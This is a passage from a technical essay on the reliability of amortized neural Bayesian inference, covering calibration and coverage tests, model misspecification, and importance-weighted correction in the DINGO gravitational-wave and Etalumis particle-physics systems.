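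### Why real networks miss the optimum

A neural posterior may be inaccurate because the network is too small, there are too few simulations, or training stops at a poor solution. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

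A limited family of output distributions can make a network's predictions much worse. Mittal and colleagues tested a network with a normalizing flow on a nonlinear regression with one input. Its average squared prediction error was 16.1, compared with 65.9 for random guessing and 0.37 for a form of MCMC. The same kind of network had an error of only 0.39 when they trained it on the divergence that ordinary variational inference uses. The first network probably did badly because quite different parameter settings explained the same data. Training on the average log score heavily penalises missing any of these settings, so a network that cannot represent them separately spreads probability over the bad settings in between. Training on the variational objective avoids this because the network can concentrate on one good setting, but it requires the joint density, which most simulators lack.

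Another error comes from using one network for every data set. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer and colleagues (2018) studied networks that infer the latent variables behind images, and divided the divergence for each image into two parts. The approximation gap is the divergence that would remain if the best distribution in the chosen family were fitted to that image alone. The amortization gap is the extra divergence from using the shared network instead. Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, and the network returns a Gaussian with mean 2.3 and variance 1. The Gaussian family contains the exact posterior, so the approximation gap is zero and the amortization gap is 0.3²/2 = 0.045.

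On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the two gaps were about equal. The amortization gap was larger on pictures of clothing and much larger on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. Enlarging the network mainly reduced the amortization gap. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes another remedy, which is to optimise the network's answer separately for each data point. This loses some of the speed and again requires the joint density.

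Users of simulators who care about only one data set can instead use sequential methods, which train in rounds. Each round simulates mostly from parameters that were plausible under the previous round's estimate of the posterior. The final estimate is accurate, if at all, only near that data set, so it is no longer amortized.

### Coverage on seven scientific problems

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference*, tested how often such methods produce overconfident posteriors. The journal version is titled *A Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference* (2022). Two of the seven algorithms they compared, neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation, were amortized. Three others were sequential neural methods, which estimated the posterior, the ratio or the likelihood (the probability of the data given the parameters). The last two were older,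 non-neural methods, which keep the parameters whose simulated data most resemble the real data.

The seven test problems included an artificial one with a complicated posterior, a queue, an epidemic on a grid, and populations of predators and prey. The other three came from physics: particle collisions, streams of stars disturbed by dark matter, and gravitational waves from two black holes. Each method used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations.

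They measured expected coverage. One repeatedly draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and finds the smallest region that contains, say, 95 per cent of the approximate posterior's probability. Expected coverage is the share of repetitions in which the true parameters lie inside that region. For exact posteriors it is 95 per cent. A lower figure means the method is overconfident, and a higher one means it is conservative.

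Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. The study presents coverage curves for each combination of method, problem and simulation budget, but gives no overall rate of overconfidence. Overconfidence was usually worst with few simulations and with non-amortized methods, even though these are designed to save simulations. A large budget did not guarantee good coverage. The problems had at most three parameters to infer, and Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse behaviour with more.

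The evidence is stronger for the amortized methods, which were tested on at least 5,000 simulated data sets, than for the others, which were tested on 300. If true coverage is 95 per cent, the typical sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points with 5,000 tests and 1.3 points with 300. Measured coverage of 93 per cent would therefore be clear evidence of overconfidence with 5,000 tests but not with 300.

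Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than the individual networks did on average. Suppose two networks return Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred at −0.4 and 0.4. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.64, so disagreement between the networks adds uncertainty. But the average could still be overconfident, and an error that all the networks share does not widen it. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations did not always help, perhaps because each then had fewer distinct examples.

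Users can also correct the coverage after training. If the 99 per cent regions contain the truth only 95 per cent of the time, they can report those as 95 per cent regions. Delaunoy describes changes to the training, including a penalty called balancing that pushes networks towards calibrated or underconfident answers.

Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer conservative posteriors, because excluding a true value can misdirect research, while failing to exclude a false one does less harm. This makes sense for someone who uses a posterior to rule out theories, but it is less convincing for a system that has to act. A doctor, for example, gets little help from a method that puts the probability of every disease near its prior.

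### A calibration test that the prior passes

Simulation-based calibration, or SBC, checks the approximate posterior at all credibility levels at once. One draws a true parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, draws 99 samples from the network's posterior and counts how many are below the true value. If the posterior is exact, the true value and the 99 samples come from the same distribution, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely and the histogram of counts over many repetitions should be flat. When posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside the range of the samples, and the histogram rises at both ends.

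A network that always returns the prior can pass this test without using the data, because the true value and the samples again come from the same distribution and the histogram is flat. In the alarm model, it would put the probability of a burglary at 0.003 whether or not the alarm had sounded. A burglary occurs in 0.3 per cent of all simulated cases, so the network is perfectly calibrated, but after an alarm its answer is too low by a factor of 61. Hermans and colleagues point out that expected coverage has the same weakness.

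Calibration tests also fail to detect when a network uses only some of the data. Suppose a network discards the second half of every recording and returns the exact posterior given the first half. Its posteriors are calibrated, even though they are less certain than they should be given the full recording.

The average log score, calculated on fresh simulations, penalises a network for ignoring information in the data. It can show which of two networks is closer to the exact posterior on average, but not how close either one is, because the best achievable score is the average log density of the exact posterior, which nobody knows.

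Delaunoy gives an example in which SBC and the average log score disagree. A simulator models a falling feather, and the task is to infer the strength of gravity and the feather's drag coefficient from how long it takes to fall. All the networks trained on the same 10,000 simulations. On 1,000 test data sets, SBC rejected neural posterior estimation with a p-value of 0.000033, which means an exact posterior would produce such an uneven histogram about once in 30,000 tests. SBC did not reject neural ratio estimation, whose p-value was 0.22. But neural posterior estimation had the higher average log score, 1.55 compared with 0.897, so it was closer to the exact posterior. On a typical test, it gave the true parameters about 1.9 times as much density as neural ratio estimation did.

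The test in this example also checked only the product of gravity and drag. The fall times determine this product fairly well, but they determine gravity and drag separately much less well. A posterior could get the product right and the separate values wrong and still pass.

Some newer tests miss fewer kinds of error. TARP, which Delaunoy also describes, counts how many samples are closer than the true parameters to a random reference point. Its inventors proved that a network that passes for every reference point, with unlimited tests, produces the exact posterior. The reference points must be able to depend on the data, since otherwise the prior would pass too. Another approach trains a classifier to distinguish true parameters from the network's samples, given the data. This can expose a network that returns the prior, because that network's samples don't depend on the data. But a poor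 classifier may find no difference even when the samples are wrong.

### Good averages and bad individual answers

All these tests average over data sets, while a scientist usually has only one. Suppose a network's 95 per cent regions contain the truth 97.5 per cent of the time for nine-tenths of data sets and 72.5 per cent of the time for the rest. The average is 95 per cent, but a scientist whose data fall in the remaining tenth gets a region that is much less reliable than its stated 95 per cent.

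Rare failures are even harder to find. If a network fails badly on one data set in 100,000, a test with 5,000 simulations has only about a 5 per cent chance of including such a case. The hardness results imply that a network of manageable size must fail on some queries to certain models, but they don't rule out failures this rare.

Researchers can focus the tests more closely on the observed data. One method that Delaunoy reviews restricts the prior to parameters that could plausibly have produced those data, trains a network for that smaller region and tests it on simulations from the same region. Hermans and colleagues mention a test that estimates coverage near a given data set, but the test is itself an approximation. Where the joint density is available, as in gravitational-wave astronomy, researchers can use importance weights to check and correct the approximate posterior for a single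 data set.

### Finding the part of the network that fails

An engineer cannot tell from a poor test result alone what to fix. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to locate one common fault. In many systems, a summary network compresses the data into a short list of numbers, and an inference network turns those numbers into a posterior. If the summary loses information about a parameter, even a perfect inference network cannot recover it. Olischläger and colleagues call this loss a representation gap.

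They explain how training can get stuck in this state. Suppose some of the summary numbers carry no information early in training. The inference network then learns to give them no weight. The training signal that would improve them is proportional to that weight, so it almost disappears. As a result, the system returns a good posterior for some parameters and roughly the prior for the others. Training can escape this state, but only slowly.

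Their diagnostic compares the summary numbers with posterior means from a trusted method such as MCMC, and reports the correlation for the combination of parameters that the summary tracks worst. A value near 1 means that the summary has kept the information about the means, so any remaining error probably comes from elsewhere. A low value suggests that the summary network is at fault. When no trusted method is available, one can compare the summary with the true simulated parameters, but then even a perfect summary may score below 1. If the data leave 36 per cent of a parameter's variance unexplained, the highest possible correlation is √0.64, or 0.8.

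One test used simulated images of gravitational lenses, in which a massive object bends the light from a galaxy behind it. The model had 17 parameters. The lowest correlation was 0.61 with one type of inference network and 0.73 with another. Olischläger and colleagues then added a training penalty that makes some of the summary numbers predict the parameters directly. This raised the lowest correlation to at least 0.87 and also improved the log score.

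In a study of eye movements, the same penalty helped the system recover two parameters that it had previously inferred poorly, but the calibration error stayed about the same. Checking calibration alone would therefore have missed most of the problem.

The penalty does not fix every fault. In a model of how mice exchange gut bacteria, it barely improved the worst of four summary networks, and Olischläger and colleagues attributed that network's poor performance to its architecture. The diagnostic shows which part of a system has lost information, but a person still can't tell what the individual weights do. It also reveals little about whether the posterior has the right width, because it uses only means.

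### Why the tests are affordable

Supporters of amortized inference can reply that most of these tests are impractical to run on the alternatives. *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a software package for simulation-based inference, makes this point about SBC. SBC needs posteriors for hundreds or thousands of simulated data sets. A trained network produces them with very little computation, while a method that starts again for each data set would need a prohibitive amount.

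The computing times reported by Hermans and colleagues support this. On the problems common to all methods, evaluating an amortized method took about 200 days of processor time on average, compared with 2,800 for a method that was not amortized. The non-amortized evaluation covered only 300 posteriors per setting, whereas an amortized method could be tested on 100,000 data sets in hours or days. For the star streams, 1,000 simulations took about 11 hours on one core. Hermans and colleagues did not attempt 300 separate analyses at the largest simulation budget, because simulating the data would have taken a single core about 49 years. SIGVISA's two-week run used about 40,000 core-hours, so repeating it on 1,000 simulated fortnights would take about 40 million core-hours.

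The tests are also more informative when inference is amortized, because they examine the same network that will analyse the real data. For a method that starts afresh for each dataset, they show only how well the procedure tends to work, and the run on the real data may go worse than usual. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend amortized methods for sensitive applications, even though sequential ones are faster to train. They also expected a similar study of MCMC to find similar overconfidence.

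These tests are a good answer to the claim that an opaque inference routine must have an unknown error. Engineers can estimate a network's average performance on simulated data to within a fraction of a percentage point without understanding its weights. They rarely have the compute to do the same for a long MCMC run, even though they understand every step of it. But the estimate applies only to data that come from the simulator.

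### When real data differ from the simulator

Real data never match a simulator perfectly. Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) noted in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* that earlier studies that found neural methods accurate had tested them only on problems where the simulator was correct. Hermans and colleagues also assumed a correct simulator.

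Even exact inference can be confidently wrong about the world if the model is wrong. Suppose an unknown quantity has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and ten measurements of it have independent Gaussian errors of variance 1. The posterior mean is the sum of the measurements divided by 11. If nine measurements add up to zero and someone mistypes the tenth as 50, the exact posterior has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, because the model doesn't allow for typing errors.

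A neural network can add a second error. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on another software package, explains that MCMC, if it converges, returns the posterior of the assumed model even when that model is wrong, but an amortized network may not. In the example, the measurements average 5, and the simulator produces an average that far from zero only about twice in a million runs. A single measurement so far from the others practically never occurs in training. Training therefore doesn't determine the network's output for such data, and the output might be 4.5 or something quite different. The review *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference* warns that the resulting posteriors can be biased and their stated uncertainty misleading.

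Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, studied this problem in a model of quick decisions. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The parameters are the rate at which evidence builds up, the distance between the boundaries, and the time the person needs for everything else, such as pressing the button. They first compared a network with MCMC on clean simulated data, using 500 data sets of 200 decisions each:

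| Parameter | Typical error, network | Typical error, MCMC | Average posterior standard deviation, network | Average posterior standard deviation, MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of evidence | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Distance between boundaries | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.068 |
| Other time | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.012 |

The network was as accurate as MCMC, although its posteriors were somewhat wider for two of the parameters. The comparison left out 29 data sets on which MCMC had not converged, and these may have been the hardest. The network produced a posterior for all 500 data sets, but it has no equivalent of a convergence warning, so its posteriors for those 29 may not be accurate.

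Careless responses can spoil this agreement. The "other time" must be shorter than the fastest reaction in the data, so one accidental early button press can distort its estimate and then the other two estimates. As a remedy, Wu and colleagues tested adding contaminated observations to the training simulations. When they drew these from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, a single outlier could shift the network's estimate by only a limited amount, and it took a substantially larger share of bad data before the estimates broke down. In the mistyped-measurement example, by contrast, the exact posterior mean moves by 1/11 for every unit added to the outlier, without limit.

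This remedy changes the model, since the network now approximates the posterior assuming that some data are contaminated. It is somewhat less accurate when the data are clean, and it protects only against faults similar to those the designers included. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) instead describes a method that learns from real data how they differ from the simulator's output, and the method is robust when the learned error model can account for the difference. Other researchers train the summary network to make real and simulated data look alike, but Olischläger and colleagues cite work showing that this changes the target from the exact posterior to a posterior for adjusted data.

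A system can also try to recognise unfamiliar data and withhold its answer. *BayesFlow 2* includes a check of whether the summary of the real data is typical of summaries of simulated data. The check can only find differences that the summary preserves. If the summary contains little more than an average, data with an ordinary average and a very unusual spread will look normal.

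## Gravitational-wave analysis with DINGO: correcting a neural posterior with the physical model

Most simulators have no computable joint density, but gravitational-wave models have one. Astronomers can therefore use importance weights to check, and often correct, a neural posterior for a single recording. The best-documented example is DINGO, a neural network for analysing mergers of black holes and neutron stars.

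### Inferring the source of a signal

Two black holes that orbit each other give off gravitational waves, spiral inwards and merge. The LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy record the waves as a tiny stretching of space. The signal depends on 15 parameters: two masses, six numbers for the spins, two for the sky position, and the distance, tilt, orientation, time and phase of the merger.

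A waveform model, which approximates the solutions of Einstein's equations, predicts the signal for any choice of parameters. Astronomers usually assume that the rest of the recording is Gaussian noise whose strength at each frequency they can estimate from nearby data. The likelihood then has a simple formula:

log likelihood = constant − ½ × sum over frequencies of (data − predicted signal)² / noise variance

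Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives the joint density, which takes one waveform simulation to compute. The evidence is an integral over all 15 parameters, and a grid with only ten values for each would need 10^15 waveforms.

Standard programs such as LALInference, which uses MCMC, avoid the integral, but they typically need millions of waveforms to produce about 10,000 independent samples, which takes hours to months (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2021, *Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation*). The most realistic waveform models are also the slowest. Astronomers who want to point a telescope at a merger before its light fades cannot wait that long.

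### DINGO's network

Dax and colleagues trained DINGO by neural posterior estimation on five million simulated waveforms, adding fresh noise during training. This took about ten days on one graphics processor. Each detector supplies 24,096 numbers, which describe the recording and the noise level at each frequency. An embedding network compresses them to 128 features, and a normalizing flow turns those features into a posterior. Because the noise level is part of the input, the same network works when a detector becomes noisier or quieter.

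A signal reaches the detectors at slightly different times, and neural networks have trouble learning the effect of these time shifts. DINGO therefore alternates between estimating the arrival times and shifting the recordings to align them. With 30 rounds, it produces 50,000 samples in about 20 seconds.

The network passed a calibration test on 1,000 simulated signals. Dax and colleagues then compared it with LALInference on eight real events, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69. The average was 0.0009, slightly more than the 0.0007 between LALInference runs that differ only in their random seeds. But six of the eight events had at least one parameter above 0.002, the limit below which astronomers treat two results as indistinguishable. The comparison also required running LALInference, which is slow, and this removes the network's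 speed advantage.

### Weighting the samples

Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, replaced that comparison with importance weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n sets of parameters from the network and record the density q that the network gives to each.
2. Simulate the waveform for each set and calculate the likelihood and the prior.
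3. Give each set the weight w = likelihood × prior / q, and estimate the posterior and the evidence from the weights.
4. Calculate the effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), and divide it by n to get the sample efficiency.

The alarm model illustrates the correction. Suppose a network gives a burglary a probability of 0.5 after an alarm, when the correct posterior probability is 0.18. Of 1,000 samples from the network, about 500 are burglaries. Each of these has weight 0.0024006 / 0.5 = 0.0048, and each of the others has weight 0.0107477 / 0.5 = 0.0215. The burglaries' share of the total weight is 0.18, the correct posterior probability, and the average weight is 0.01315, the evidence.

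The effective sample size is 713, so correcting the network loses some precision. With a perfect network, every sample would have the same weight and the effective sample size would be 1,000. If a single sample had nearly all the weight, the effective sample size would be close to 1.

The efficiency ε also determines the standard error of the log evidence, which is √((1 − ε) / (nε)) for n samples. With 100,000 samples and an efficiency of 10 per cent, the error is about 0.009.

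Dax and colleagues found that the network often failed to learn the phase and returned the phase's prior instead. Since the likelihood is available, they calculate it at 5,001 phases for each sample and draw the phase from the resulting distribution. They reuse parts of the waveform, so this takes barely more computation than evaluating the likelihood once.

### Results on real events

They first compared the corrected network with LALInference on two events. They also ran Bilby, another standard program, using nested sampling, which usually estimates the evidence better than MCMC does. Differences are Jensen–Shannon divergences from LALInference:

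| Event | Method | Average difference | Largest difference | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW150914 | Network alone | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | none |
| GW150914 | Network with weights | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | −15831.87 ± 0.01 |
| GW150914 | Bilby | 0.0018 | 0.0040 | −15831.78 ± 0.10 |
| GW151012 | Network alone | 0.0090 | 0.0534 | none |
| GW151012 | Network with weights | 0.0007 | 0.0022 | −16412.88 ± 0.01 |
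| GW151012 | Bilby | 0.0011 | 0.0041 | −16412.73 ± 0.09 |

The uncorrected network was noticeably wrong about the second event. After weighting, it was closer to LALInference than Bilby was.

The main study covered 42 black-hole mergers, each analysed with two waveform models. The median efficiency was 10.9 per cent with the faster model and 4.4 per cent with the slower one. Analysing an event with 100,000 samples on one GPU and 64 CPU cores took less than an hour with the faster model and about ten hours with the slower one. A standard sampler would have needed several months per event with the slower model, so nobody could check those results directly.

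Efficiency fell below 1 per cent for four events with the faster model and eight with the slower one. Some of these recordings contained glitches, bursts of instrument noise. GW200129 (0.1 and 0.4 per cent) had a glitch and possibly a strongly wobbling orbit that neither waveform model describes well. GW200322 (0.0 and 0.1 per cent) may not have been a merger. In other cases the masses lay near the edge of the range used in training.

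Dax and colleagues also tried to fool the network. Starting from random noise, they adjusted a fake recording until the network returned almost the same posterior as it did for GW150914. The fake looked nothing like the real recording, but the network's output didn't indicate a problem. Checking that output against the physical model exposed the fake: the efficiency was 0.006 per cent, compared with 1.48 per cent when the same network analysed the real data. The image classifiers that Russell criticised can't be checked this way because they have no likelihood to test their answers against.

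### Neutron stars and later networks

Neutron-star signals last for minutes, but DINGO became unreliable for signals longer than about 16 seconds. In *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2025) got around this limit using a rough estimate of the chirp mass, a combination of the two stars' masses that controls how quickly the signal rises in pitch. The estimate let them remove most of the oscillation and compress the data about a hundredfold. The compression works only for chirp masses near the estimate, so they trained one network on many narrow chirp-mass priors and gave it the applicable prior as an input.

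The new version infers all 17 parameters and calculates the weights in about one second. Its average efficiency ranged from 31 to 63 per cent across four experiments. For GW170817, the first neutron-star merger detected, the efficiency was 10.8 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for conventional methods. The network's sky regions were typically 30 per cent smaller than those from the program that astronomers use for rapid alerts. To check whether the compression affected the results, Dax and colleagues also calculated the weights from the uncompressed data. This took 13 seconds for 50,000 samples and made a negligible difference.

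Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, trained a single network that can handle missing detectors and restricted frequency ranges. Its median efficiency was 4.2 per cent on 48 black-hole mergers, while a fixed network's was 1.4 per cent on the 30 events that the fixed network could analyse. The collaboration that runs the detectors asks for 5,000 effective samples, which requires about 120,000 proposals at 4.2 per cent efficiency and five million at 0.1 per cent.

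The event GW190517 at first had an efficiency of 0 per cent in every analysis that included the Hanford detector. This was a sign of a mistake in preparing the data. The estimate of that detector's noise had missed some excess power around 500 Hz, and a better estimate raised the efficiency to as much as 2.17 per cent.

Louder signals are a harder test because they give narrower posteriors. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) applies DINGO to simulated data from a planned space-based detector. For one source the efficiency was 0.05 per cent, so 100,000 proposals would be equivalent to about 50 samples, and random fluctuations dominated the corrected posterior. Weighting could show that the network's answer was imprecise but could not correct it without much more computation.

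### What the weights make unnecessary

The weighted estimate converges to the physical model's posterior whether or not anyone understands the network, because the network only proposes parameters, which are then weighted using the physical model. Two completely different networks would lead to the same posterior given enough samples, and would differ only in how many they needed. The fourth premise of the dilemma, that nobody understands how such a network works, is still true of DINGO, but it no longer implies that nobody can vouch for the answer.

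*Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which extends DINGO to 21 parameters, states that this convergence requires the proposal to cover the support of the posterior, meaning every region where the posterior has nonzero probability. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) adds that the effective sample size must be adequate, and that a finite weighted sample is not a set of exact posterior draws.

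The number of samples needed can also grow very quickly with the number of latent variables. If 15 independent parameters each had an efficiency of 90 per cent, the overall efficiency would be 0.9^15, or about 21 per cent. For 1,000 such parameters, it would be about 10^−46. Correction is therefore much harder in models with thousands of latent variables, such as the particle-physics program in the next section.

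### A mode that the samples miss

A low effective sample size exposes many bad proposals, but a high one does not prove that a proposal is good. Suppose a posterior has two separate modes, with 70 and 30 per cent of the probability. The network reproduces the shape of each perfectly but proposes the smaller one with a probability of only 10^−4. The chance that 1,000 samples all miss it is

(1 − 10^−4)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

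When this happens, every sample has the same weight, so the effective sample size is 1,000 out of 1,000, the best possible value. But the estimated probability of the smaller mode is 0 instead of 0.3, and the evidence estimate is 30 per cent too low. The formula for the error in the evidence estimate gives zero.

If one sample does land in the smaller mode, its weight is more than 4,000 times that of any other. The effective sample size falls to about 1.5, and the smaller mode's estimated probability rises to 0.81. That estimate is also poor, but the low effective sample size gives the user a warning.

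Larger samples make a silent failure less likely. With 100,000 proposals, about ten would land in the smaller mode, and the chance of missing it would be about 1 in 22,000. The effective sample size would be around 110, low enough to prompt an investigation. But 100,000 samples would still miss a mode proposed with probability 10^−6 about 90 per cent of the time.

Trained networks do fail in this way. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) describes tests of normalizing flows on a distribution with eight separate modes in 16 dimensions. Flows that found only two of the modes had efficiencies between 91 and 97 per cent, even though they missed 78 to 87 per cent of the probability.

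Those flows had minimised the divergence that ordinary variational inference uses. In the two-mode example this divergence is 0.36, and it hardly changes if the network drops the smaller mode. DINGO's training minimises the same divergence with the two distributions swapped. This reversed divergence is 2.15 in the example and rises to 4.92 if the network proposes the smaller mode with probability 10^−8. It has no upper limit. Training therefore pushes DINGO to cover every mode, usually with tails that are too wide. The weights can correct wide tails, but this requires more samples.

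Dax and colleagues overstate this when they describe it as a guarantee that the method does not miss secondary modes. An infinite penalty rules out a probability of zero, but not one of 10^−4. Training also averages the penalty over simulated recordings, so if the network neglected the smaller mode only in a kind of recording that makes up one in 100,000 simulations, the average penalty would be about 0.00002, too small to notice. Dax and colleagues report in their supplement that on real data the network occasionally samples parts of the parameter space far too rarely, and that a small sample can then underestimate both the evidence and its error.

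They suggest plotting the estimated evidence against the number of samples. A sudden jump means that a sample has reached a neglected region, but a smooth plot does not rule out such a region. The estimate for GW200129 did not stabilize.

*Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) recommends calculating the effective sample size from samples of the correct distribution instead of the network's own. In the two-mode example, this gives an efficiency of about 0.1 per cent instead of 100 per cent. Such samples normally come from MCMC, which must itself have found both modes. The true parameters of simulated recordings can be used instead, but they cannot show whether the network has missed a mode for a particular real recording.

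Dax and colleagues ran this kind of check after noticing that Bilby's evidence was slightly higher than theirs for both events in the table, which a missed mode could have caused. For GW151012, they ran Bilby 50 times, trained a new flow on the roughly one million resulting samples and used it as the proposal. The log evidence was −16412.89, almost identical to DINGO's −16412.88. They acknowledge that the two estimates are not fully independent, so a shared bias is still possible.

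### When the physical model is wrong

The importance weights measure how closely the network's posterior matches the one implied by the physical model, but not whether that model is correct. If the network reproduced a wrong model's posterior exactly, the sampling efficiency would still be 100 per cent. Efficiency fell for recordings with glitches only because the network had not been trained on such data and so failed to reproduce the wrong model's posterior.

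Astronomers recently found an error in the likelihood itself. Before analysing a recording, they fade it in and out with a "window". *GWTC-4.0* (2025), which describes the methods for a catalogue of detections, reports that five standard programs, including LALInference and Bilby, wrongly applied a correction for the power lost to fading. This made the likelihood too narrow and overstated signal strength by a factor of 1.21 in one setting and 1.07 in another. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) shows that the correction biases the inferred parameters.

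Kofler and colleagues note that the 2022 DINGO study had also mishandled this factor, which probably lowered its efficiencies. The close agreement between DINGO, LALInference and Bilby therefore did not rule out this mistake. Calibration tests on simulated signals confirmed it, and because the likelihood is an explicit formula, astronomers could find and remove the wrong factor.

The assumption of steady Gaussian noise is harder to fix. A loud glitch overlapped with GW170817, and Dax and colleagues think it may explain why the merger's true position lay in the outer part of the region their network inferred from pre-merger data. They propose training future networks on real detector noise, including glitches. This might make the posteriors more accurate, but the likelihood for such noise either takes a lot of computation or is unavailable. Without the likelihood, users could not compute importance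 weights and would again have to rely on the network's average performance in simulations.

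## Particle physics with Etalumis: neural proposals inside a large probabilistic program

DINGO's importance weights require a likelihood formula, which most simulators lack. One way round this is to treat every random choice inside the simulator as a latent variable. The probability of a complete run is then a product with one factor per choice, so importance weights can be computed, but the posterior covers thousands of variables instead of DINGO's 15. *Etalumis* (Baydin, Shao et al., 2019) tried this on Sherpa, a particle-physics simulator with nearly a million lines of C++ code.

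### Recording and steering a simulator

Sherpa simulates collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Whenever it makes a random choice, it requests a number between 0 and 1 from a random-number generator. Baydin and colleagues redirected these requests to an outside program, which records each number and can let an inference algorithm choose it. They did not have to rewrite Sherpa, because it already had an interface for external generators.

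Each request has an address, built from the chain of function calls that led to it. An execution trace records one complete run as a sequence of addresses, with the prior distribution and the value drawn at each. Traces vary in length because one choice can determine which others follow. For example, a particle that decays into three others instead of two requires extra momenta. Parts of Sherpa also use rejection sampling, which draws candidates until one meets a condition, so a trace has no maximum length.

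A second program simulates the detector as a block of 35 × 35 × 20 cells that register energy. It also supplies the likelihood, which is the probability of a given reading if certain particles hit the detector. Inference means finding which runs of Sherpa could have produced the reading.

The addresses connect the results to the source code. Early in the project, the traces were too long to train a network on efficiently. *Improvements to Inference Compilation for Probabilistic Programming in Large-Scale Scientific Simulators* (2017) describes how the researchers used a map of the addresses in 988 traces to find the lines of code responsible.

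Individual latent variables are still harder to interpret than those in the alarm model, because nearly all of them are uniform random numbers that have a physical meaning only after further calculation. For the most important one, the type of decay, the researchers replaced the uniform number with an explicit choice from a list.

### Inference compilation

Sherpa's code does not provide derivatives, which rules out the faster kinds of MCMC and most variational methods. Baydin and colleagues used a simple random walk over traces as a reference. Their main method was inference compilation, which Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, had introduced for programs of any structure. It has four steps:

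1. Run the simulator many times and save each trace with its detector reading.
2. Train a recurrent network, which works through a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. At each step it receives the reading, the current address and the previous value, and outputs a distribution for the next value. The training objective is the same as in neural posterior estimation.
3. Given a new reading, run the simulator again, but draw each random number from the network's distribution instead of the prior.
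4. Weight each finished run:

weight = likelihood of the reading × product over all choices of (prior probability / proposal probability)

The network gains new layers whenever training reaches an address for the first time. It had about 157 million parameters after training on 3 million traces and 172 million after 15 million traces.

The weights reversed the network's prediction in one of the five test cases in Baydin, Heinrich and colleagues (2018), *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in the Quest for Physics Beyond the Standard Model*. Some decays are about 10,000 times more common than others, so the researchers trained the network on equal numbers of each type to give it enough examples of the rare ones. The event in this test was a rare decay that looked like a common one, and the network gave a higher probability to the rare type. The weights, which use the original prior, moved most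 of the probability to the common type and left a little on the rare one, in agreement with MCMC.

### The tau experiment

The test events were decays of the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron that helps physicists study the Higgs boson. For the 2019 study, Baydin and colleagues generated 15 million traces (1.7 terabytes) and trained the network on 1,024 supercomputer nodes with a total of 32,768 processor cores. About 25,000 latent variables appeared across the experiments.

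Nobody knows the exact posterior for such a model, so MCMC had to serve as the reference. In the 2018 study, one chain started from the trace that had produced the simulated reading and another from a random trace. They agreed after about a million steps. This is a stronger check than usual because one chain started at a known good explanation, which is possible only with simulated data. Both chains could still miss another region of high posterior probability.

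The MCMC run of 7.7 million traces took 115 hours on one node. With the trained network, 2 million weighted traces took 30 minutes on 24 nodes, which Baydin and colleagues describe as a 230-fold speed-up. The two posteriors agreed closely on the quantities plotted, including the tau's momentum, the energies of its decay products and the type of decay.

Most of the speed-up came from using more nodes. Half an hour on 24 nodes is 12 node-hours, so the saving in computation was only about tenfold. MCMC can also use many nodes by running separate chains, but each chain has to repeat the first million steps, which take about 15 hours. Training the 2018 network took two days on 32 nodes, or about 1,500 node-hours, so the network saved computation overall only after about 15 events. That much training is reasonable for a collider that produces millions of collisions a second, but 12 node-hours per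 event is still far too slow to analyse more than a tiny fraction of them.

The MCMC reference was also imprecise. Successive traces were so similar that each independent sample took about 100,000 steps, so the 115-hour run was equivalent to roughly 70 independent samples. With 70 samples, an estimated probability of 0.5 has a typical error of 0.06, and a decay with posterior probability 0.02 would appear only once or twice. The agreement therefore rules out large errors in the network's weighted answer but not moderate ones.

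### How the number of samples grows

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that importance sampling requires roughly e^D samples, where D is the divergence of the proposal from the posterior, meaning the average of log (posterior / proposal) over draws from the posterior. This holds when the logarithm is close to D for most of those draws. If it typically varies by s, somewhat more than e^(D + s) samples are enough and somewhat fewer than e^(D − s) are too few.

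Divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A Gaussian proposal with the right width but a mean off by 0.45 standard deviations has a divergence of 0.1 nats, which is a small mismatch. But the divergences of independent variables add up. With 500 such variables the total is 50 nats, and the required number of samples is about e^50, or 5 × 10^21. A computer drawing a million samples a second would need about 160 million years. Because s is 10 in this example, the theorem only places the requirement somewhere around e^40 to e^60, but even e^40 is more than 10^17.

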